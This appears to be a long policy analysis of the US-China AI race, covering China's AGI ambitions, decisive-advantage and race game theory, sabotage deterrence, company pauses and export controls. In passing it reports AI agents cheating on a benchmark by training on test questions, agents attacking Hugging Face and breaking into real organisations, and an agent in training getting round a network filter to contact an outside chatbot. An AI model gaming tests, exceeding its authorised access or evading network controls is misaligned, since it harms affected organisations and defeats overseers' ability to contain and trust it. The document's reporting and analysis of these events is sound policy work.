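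Politicians and officials spread the idea too. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed earlier research and attributed the narrative mainly to state actors and policy commentators, who treated AI as a matter of national security. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. At one, Senator Chris Coons suggested that AI built on American values could guard against the spread of the "Chinese system".

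In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. According to Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI for a decisive advantage. Americans created much of the story of a race to AGI, but they based it on China's real ambition to lead the world in AI, which it set out in a 2017 plan.

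### What the Chinese state funds and what Chinese companies want

AI Plus, the national programme for AI adoption, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the plan may not be referring to AGI.

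State spending also suggests that China is not sprinting to AGI. The national venture fund is not only for AI, and the government has made no visible effort to pool the country's scarce computing power in one project, which a sprint to AGI would probably require.

Beijing has also restricted its own companies' access to chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none there by early 2026. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and favours narrower export controls, but the purchasing rule is good evidence whoever reports it. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought it would settle the balance of power,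 would probably have bought every good chip on offer. Beijing preferred to protect its own chipmakers, which makes sense if it is planning for a longer competition.

The companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's primary objective (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

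Chinese AI companies have much less money to spend on AGI than American ones. Z.ai has raised about $2 billion, including from its public share sale, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. That would make robots more important than ever-larger language models.

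Chinese officials' statements have changed more than their spending has:

- **April 2025:** Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI was "a strategic technology" and that China must master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).
- **June 2026:** A foreign ministry spokeswoman said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", as reported in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).
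- **September 2026:** After the Washington summit, the ministry said it respected the American term "superintelligence" and would look for common ground, according to CRI's *외교부 대변인, 인공지능 문제 관련 기자 질문에 답변* (2026).
- **October 2026:** Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said the two countries should develop and govern AI together and keep it under human control, in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).
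- **November 2026:** The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival.

The diplomats' words are weak evidence, because a country that is behind has good reason to deny that it is racing. The *Qiushi* article is better evidence of what party members are being asked to consider. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though it includes no call to slow down. Officials who come to see superintelligence as a serious danger may also decide that it is worth competing for.

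Beijing already shows signs of treating AI as a security matter. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Beijing warned leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, where officials might detain them or press them for secrets.

Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the state is competing hard for adoption and self-sufficiency. There is no public evidence that the state is racing to build AGI. A secret project is possible, but its data centres would be hard to hide. The US government hasn't raced consistently either, since it allowed the H200 sales and one White House adviser called the idea of imminent AGI a "distraction".

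If a Chinese company came close to AGI, officials could quickly give it chips and money or take control of the project. A Chinese company could also reach AGI soon after an American one without any state plan. The absence of a state race is therefore a reason to doubt that China will reach AGI first, but not a reason to assume that it will stay far behind.

### How a small lead could become decisive

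The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to bring "complete world domination". Amadori and colleagues set out how supporters of this idea expect AI to produce such a lead:

1. AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, so progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers.
2. The leader's AI is better at this work, so its advantage in ability grows.
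3. The leader uses its AI to develop and build new weapons, cyberattack tools and defences.
4. These allow it to disable the rival's forces, including its nuclear weapons, at little cost. It can then stop every other AI project.

If China follows the same path as the United States six months later, and progress is speeding up, the gap in ability between their AI systems will grow even though the lead stays at six months. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks that a lead of only a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. But the leader would have to use its advantage before the rival reached the same point.

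### Whether AI research would keep speeding up

Better AI does more research, but the remaining problems may be harder. Suppose AI does all the research and takes six months to double its own research speed. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the faster AI will finish it in four and a half months, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, it will need nine months, and progress will slow.

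Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over 10 times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of such an acceleration, partly because research tends to get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research also requires computing power for experiments, and thinking faster doesn't provide more of it.

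AI already helps with AI research. Amodei said in September that this help was the main reason progress had sped up since the summer, and Rendall and colleagues think the central role of coding agents may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. They cite PostTrainBench, a test from March 2026 that gave AI agents 10 hours on one chip to train small language models for particular tasks. The best agent's models scored 23% on average, compared with 51% for versions trained by the models' developers. The agents beat the developers on a few narrow tasks, and sometimes cheated by training on the test questions.

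Newer agents would probably do better, but the test is still a reason to distinguish speeding up researchers' work from replacing them. The evidence supports the claim that AI is accelerating AI research now, but not that the acceleration will sustain itself.

### Copying, theft and cheap models

A rival can shorten a lead by copying the leader's work. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years, partly because Soviet spies stole the design. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the writer Dan Wang says he expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Chinese companies already learn from American models through distillation and published research.

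An old prediction by Anthropic gives some reason to agree with him. In an investor presentation that leaked in 2023, the company wrote that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. Chinese companies have so far stayed within months of the leaders, though the later models that would properly test the prediction are only beginning to appear.

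Copying might become harder if an American company kept its best model for its own research. Chinese companies couldn't distill a model they had no access to, so they would have to steal it. Even then, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, so it could run many more copies of the same model as AI researchers. This is the best reply to the objection that China could steal the model, although it holds only while the chip gap lasts.

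Graylin makes a related objection, that AI models are becoming cheap and interchangeable. He notes that Chinese models that came within a few percent of the best American ones cost about a tenth as much to use, and that some small models that run on an iPhone now perform about as well as the best models did a year earlier. His estimate of the American lead, two to three months, is shorter than most. Cheap models make it hard for any company to earn monopoly profits from abilities that are a year old. But they don't rule out a decisive advantage from a much more capable model that its owner never puts on sale.

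### From software to military power

Someone would still have to build the weapons that AI designed. China may have the advantage here, since it accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. If both countries had similar designs, China might be able to build the weapons sooner.

Armies are also slow to adopt software. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work. He cites reports that the Pentagon planned its operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. An emergency would shorten these delays, but a six-month lead could still end before the military made good use of it.

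Cyberattacks are the main exception, because a government can use a new hacking tool almost at once. Even this advantage may be brief. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but Graylin says that tests weeks later found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, to be about as good at hacking.

Military superiority doesn't guarantee control either. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. But stopping a rival's AI projects would be easier than occupying the country. The attacker would need to disable a limited number of data centres and chip factories, and survive the response.

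### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The greatest difficulty for an attacker is China's retaliation. China has about 600 nuclear warheads. If an attack destroyed 99% of them, six would remain, and each could destroy much of a city. The attacker would need to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at once, or shoot down almost everything that survived. It would also need to be sure in advance that this would work, without a realistic test.

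James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such an attack. A country could build decoys, move its missiles more often or make more of them. AI could help it hide its missiles as well as help the attacker find them. Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. But China would probably see such a build-up long before it was complete.

Fearon is probably right about a lead of months. If the lead is many years, or AI becomes as far beyond people as its supporters imagine, nobody can be confident that Fearon is right. Deterrence may also prevent a direct attack without stopping the leading country from gradually gaining influence through cyberattacks and economic pressure too limited to justify a nuclear response.

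The argument also depends on all four steps succeeding. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of a decisive advantage would be about 24%. They aren't independent, since AI that could greatly speed up its own development would also be better at designing weapons. A decisive advantage is therefore plausible enough to plan for, but much too uncertain to assume it would follow from being first.

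### What follows for the case for racing

The two claims can be true or false separately, and each combination supports a different policy.

| | A lead would be decisive | A lead would not be decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **China is racing to AGI** | The case for racing is strongest, but so is China's reason to attack or sabotage the leader | The United States has ordinary reasons to compete, and can afford to lose some rounds |
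| **China is not racing to AGI** | The United States can protect its lead without a sprint, and an open sprint could provoke China | The case for racing is weakest, and using AI well matters more than being first |

If a lead would be decisive, that is a reason against racing as well as for it. *The Manhattan Trap*, a report that Mateusz cites, argues that belief in a decisive advantage undermines the case for racing, because the same belief implies a danger of war and of losing control of the AI.

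If a lead would not be decisive but both governments believe it would, they could spend years arming against each other and end up in a standoff like the one over nuclear weapons. The United States might still gain an advantage in bargaining or war, but it would have no easy way to make China obey. AI could still be very dangerous, because a system that can't reliably deliver victory might still be able to cause a catastrophe.

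The evidence best fits the view that the Chinese state isn't racing to AGI and that a lead would be valuable but probably not decisive. The United States still has good reasons to stay ahead, including cyberdefence and economic strength, but they don't justify accepting a large risk of catastrophe to reach AGI a few months sooner.

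## Whether a lead makes AI development safer

A country that is well ahead in AI can pause to check that its systems are safe without losing first place. But it may not use the chance, and a rival that fears the leader may cut corners to catch up. In simple models of a race, a country can widen its lead and still make a disaster more likely. American companies paused some of their work in 2026, but mostly after accidents and for a few weeks at a time.

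### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another country feel less safe. The second country arms in response, and both can end up in more danger even if neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

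AI for attack is often hard to distinguish from AI for defence. The skill that lets Claude Mythos Preview repair a browser would also help an intelligence agency break into one. Chinese officials who see a new American data centre can't tell whether it will be used for attack or defence, so they have reason to prepare for its use in attacks.

Fear of falling behind can also lead a country to risk war before its rival grows stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars when they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Germany's generals pressed for war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917.

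The dilemma assumes that both countries mainly want to be safe. If the CCP wants dominance for its own sake, American restraint won't reassure it, and a large lead may protect the United States better. Chinese officials can reason the same way about a White House that calls for "unquestioned" dominance. Neither government can prove its intentions, so each has some reason to treat the other's precautions as threats.

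### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

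A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks the rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows everything about the other, and the leader's capability is greater by *d*. The leader's best safety level, *s*, follows from what the laggard would do:

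1. To overtake the leader, the laggard must lower its own safety level to just under *s* − *d*.
2. If it does so, it wins safely with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is also the value it can expect.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the laggard can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).
4. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

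The leader has no reason to sacrifice more safety than it must to stay ahead, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if its lead *d* is larger than the enmity *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the laggard would have to cut its safety level to 0.3 to overtake, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it would gain nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would cut its safety level to overtake.

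The last row shows how a longer lead can make disaster more likely. Suppose the leader starts from the first row and restricts its rival's access to chips. Its lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4, but the rival now fears an American victory much more, and its enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. The controls would have made the race safer only if enmity had stayed below about 0.67. These numbers are invented, and real controls may have neither lengthened the lead nor increased enmity.

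The more a laggard fears losing, the more danger it will accept to avoid it. A government that expects subjugation may gamble on an untested system, while one that expects to live tolerably under the winner's rules can let a careful leader finish. The leader's stated plans for victory are therefore part of safety policy. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI could lower enmity, while his hope for "robust military superiority", or Trump's hope for dominance, could raise it.

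### Applying the model to real competitors

The model compares the lead with what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. At present that gain is probably small. Scott Alexander estimated that light safety rules would add about 2% to the cost of training, and a Chinese company that saved 2% would still be months behind. If so, the leading American company could take today's precautions without fear of being overtaken by a Chinese one. But making superintelligence safe might require far more time and computing power, and a lead of six months might then be too short.

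The formula also applies to the two leading teams, whatever their nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to each other in capability than either is to any Chinese company, so chip controls don't reduce the pressure they put on each other. Adding competitors also increases the danger. In one version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all teams are fully hostile and capability can vary by as much as safety, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

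Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the chance of disaster in their model rises from 50% to about 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close are tempted to skimp on safety. This doesn't show that rivals should avoid inspecting each other's AI projects, since the teams in the model choose their safety levels only once and can't make agreements. Countries that want to slow down together need information to see whether the other side is cheating.

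### What later models change

Newer models let countries choose to pause, or let the competition continue over time. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also allow loss of control to be much worse than losing to a rival. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses has none. Four outcomes are possible:

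- Both countries race because they fear losing more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Each would pause if the other did, but would race against a rival that raced.
- The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- Both pause whatever the other does, because the possible catastrophe is so terrible.

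The paper's formulas show that if the winner takes everything and capability mostly decides who wins, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. When the countries are level, each will join a mutual pause once it considers loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike, it will pause even against a racing rival once it puts that ratio at about 1.4. The laggard won't join the pause until it puts the ratio at about 3.6.

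A lead can therefore make the leader more careful and a joint pause harder to reach, but the world may still be safer than if both raced. If both countries put loss of control at 2 in this example, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard wins 38% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15% of those cases, so the total risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

This is more favourable to a large lead than the older model, but it relies on the strange assumption that a country can pause and still win, so the "pause" amounts to very careful development. If pausing meant stopping, the laggard would win much more often. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper concedes that the conditions for a moratorium currently appear limited.

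Experiments provide some support for the claim that those who fall behind take more risks. In a game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in every round whether to develop AI safely or unsafely. A safe round moves a company forward one step, while an unsafe round moves it one and a half steps but adds to its risk of a setback. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end wins the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind and found that falling behind made unsafe development more likely.

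The same paper calculates how large the risk must be before caution benefits a company. If each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe company's risk of a setback is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92%, both will be safe. Between those figures, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. The setback in the game hurts only the unsafe company, whereas loss of control would hurt everyone, so a company that ignored the harm to others would have even less reason to be careful.

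Secrecy has a different effect in models where the race continues over time. In one by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, two companies share the danger of a disaster. They can go on racing for ever if the danger is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains that a company whose best models stay secret for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting.

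Researchers at RAND have modelled the contest as well. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes what countries earn from AI before AGI and when they expect AGI to arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up as AI advances, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. All these models depend on quantities that nobody can measure, so they are more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for predicting what the United States or China will do.

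### How much extra risk racing would justify

An illustrative calculation shows how the choice of whether to race depends on one's opinion of Chinese leadership. Suppose an American-led future has a value of 1, loss of control a value of 0 and a Chinese-led future a value of *v*. Suppose also that the United States has a 70% chance of leading if it doesn't race and 90% if it does. The risk of losing control is 10% without a race, whichever country leads, and racing adds *x* to it.

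The expected value is 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) without racing and (0.9 − *x*) × (0.9 + 0.1*v*) with racing. Racing is worthwhile only if the second figure is larger.

| Value of a Chinese-led future (*v*) | Racing pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.7 percentage points of risk |
| 0.6 | 7.5 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points |

Someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI can accept a lot of risk to prevent it, but someone who thinks it would be only slightly worse than American leadership should accept almost none. An extra risk of 10 points makes sense only if *v* is below about 0.47. Many arguments about racing are therefore partly about how bad Chinese leadership would be, even when people mention only safety.

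The calculation also assumes that China would not respond by racing too. If it did, the American chance of leading might rise only to 75%. At *v* = 0.6, racing would then be worthwhile only if it added less than two percentage points of risk, instead of 7.5. The security dilemma matters here because a rival's reaction can remove most of the benefit of racing without removing the added risk.

### The Manhattan trap

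Supporters of racing can answer that the prize is large enough to justify the danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a prize of that size is itself a reason not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that China would therefore have reason to stop the United States before it finished.

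One argument is that a US race to build superintelligence would create a serious risk of war unless one of three conditions held. China might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race was close, and the leader would then have no spare time for safety. If the argument is right, a comfortable lead is most likely to provoke an attack just when the leader wants to use it for safety work.

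Better security doesn't remove the problem. If China can steal the American model, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to sabotage or attack the project. Even without an attack, the project could go wrong, because AI would have to improve very fast to surpass every rival army, and researchers would have little time to learn how to control it. If they succeeded, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

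Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too. They give each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

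That result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9, a country would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same. A president who expected superintelligence to obey him might well choose 9. Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, would choose a very low number, because he sees the contest as a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either finishes.

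Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the US government considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will take the 10% risk. So the trap doesn't make restraint rational for a country acting alone, but it does make an agreement valuable if each country can check that the other is keeping it.

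The argument also applies only to people who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic describes could be a general lead or part of such a race, depending on what the leader does with it. But if China believed the lead was the first stage of a bid for dominance, the danger would be much the same even if it was not.

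### Deterrence by sabotage

A leader might also hold back because it expects its rivals to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that made a reckless bid for superintelligence could expect others to sabotage it. Rivals might start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. The paper suggests building data centres away from cities so that such an attack would kill fewer people.

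If this worked, a lead would be less frightening. The country that was behind wouldn't have to cut corners, because it could stop the leader another way, and the leader would gain little by rushing. The two countries would also have a reason to agree on which projects were acceptable.

But deterrence requires both sides to recognise the forbidden act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas a bid for superintelligence might look like an ordinary training run until researchers found a better method, and that advance might leave no sign outside the building. AI companies train stronger models every few months, so the rival would have to either tolerate dangerous projects or attack harmless ones.

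Sabotage might also fail. A company can keep copies of its model in several places, so destroying one data centre may only cause a delay. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in 2025 with "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. If cyberattacks weren't enough, one nuclear power would have to decide whether to bomb another's data centres.

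The threat of sabotage may discourage an open race for dominance, but it could also make pacing harder, since it gives companies and governments a reason to hide their best models. It is a poor substitute for rules that both countries can check.

### Whether companies have used their lead for safety

OpenAI used some of its lead for safety. It was well ahead of its competitors when it finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and it spent about six months making the model safer before releasing it. But it gave much less than it had promised to the longer-term problem of controlling superintelligence. In 2023 it promised a new team working on that problem 20% of the computing power it had secured, then disbanded the team the next year. According to a Fortune report that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, it never provided the promised computing power.

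Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. That gave defenders time to fix their software, but the company kept developing stronger models and released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June.

Two months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed its policy on pausing development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

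This change has a reasonable defence. If the most careful company stops while others continue, less careful ones take over the frontier. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also takes only the precautions its lead allows. But the competitor may be American, and OpenAI is usually close behind Anthropic or ahead of it, so even a two-year lead over China might never trigger a pause under this policy. Anthropic also has an interest in deciding that its lead isn't yet significant.

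The pauses of summer 2026 had a different cause. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

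These pauses were short compared with the American lead. Two weeks is about 7% of a six-and-a-half-month lead, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that advantages in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed, and notes that the gap between American and Chinese models on one measure fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, companies that put off using theirs for safety work may find that a rival has caught up before they begin.

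The companies were nevertheless more careful than the simple race model predicts. In that model, two evenly matched teams take no precautions, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused when neither was far ahead of the other. One likely reason is that a break-in brings lawsuits, investigations and lost customers to the company responsible, so it bears much of the cost itself. Companies therefore have more reason to fix failures that other people can see than to look for a hidden flaw that might cause a disaster years later.

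OpenAI took a larger step in September, after an agent in training got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI did not have a comfortable lead over Anthropic when it shelved the release. It acted because it had found a problem in its own tests, and a longer lead over China would not have helped it find the problem sooner.

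## What export controls have achieved and provoked

Export controls are Washington's main tool for lengthening the American lead. They have left Chinese companies short of computing power, mainly by denying China the machines it needs to make good chips in large numbers. They have done less to hold back Chinese models, because Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, smuggle others and learn from American models. In 2026 Beijing held up many American chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

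### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department decides which AI chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance. This score is the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, does about 1,000 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.

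AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Without enough of this memory, Huawei can't finish its chips even when it has the processors.

Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly but may matter most. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it can't sell them to China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older ones. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says this has left SMIC stuck at the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

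American rules also bind foreign companies that use American technology. They forbid TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. But until November 2026 the rules covered the sale of chips and not their use over the internet, so a company in Beijing could rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy.

### From the first ban to the H200

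- August 2022: the Commerce Department orders Nvidia to stop selling its A100 chip to China. The order puts $400 million of sales at risk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023).
- October 2022: a general rule bans the sale to China of any AI chip as capable as the A100. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H800, for Chinese customers.
- October 2023: Washington bans the H800 too, and Nvidia designs the still weaker H20.
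- December 2024: Washington restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into tiers. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announces in May that it won't enforce the rule.
- April 2025: the Trump administration halts sales of the H20, then allows them again three months later, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
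- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming against H200 licences and began reviewing applications case by case. The seller must show that American customers have enough chips and that the buyer has adequate security, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). An independent tester must also check the chips in the United States before export. A 25% tariff on chips that enter the country for foreign customers gives the government a share of the sales.

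By 11 May the department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The rules in December 2026

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation in early 2025, so the limit allows small projects but not the training of a frontier model.

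The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Sites that share workloads count as one, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

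The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside the export rules. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't passed it by May.

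US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large quantities of Nvidia chips, of helping China obtain restricted ones. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The scandal helped three bills in Congress. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access. A version that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent.
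- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location or stock of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines, first through talks with allies and then by applying American controls to foreign companies. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. For now, licensed sales of the H200 remain legal, though Nvidia says it has stopped making the chip.

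### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Anthropic's claim that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027 comes from McGuire's analysis. He explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the quality of the chips multiplied by their quantity is what matters. He made a median forecast of Huawei's output and doubled it to get a high forecast.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
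|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chips, median forecast | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, high forecast | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, high forecast | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Anthropic therefore quotes the forecast more favorable to Huawei. In the median forecast, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

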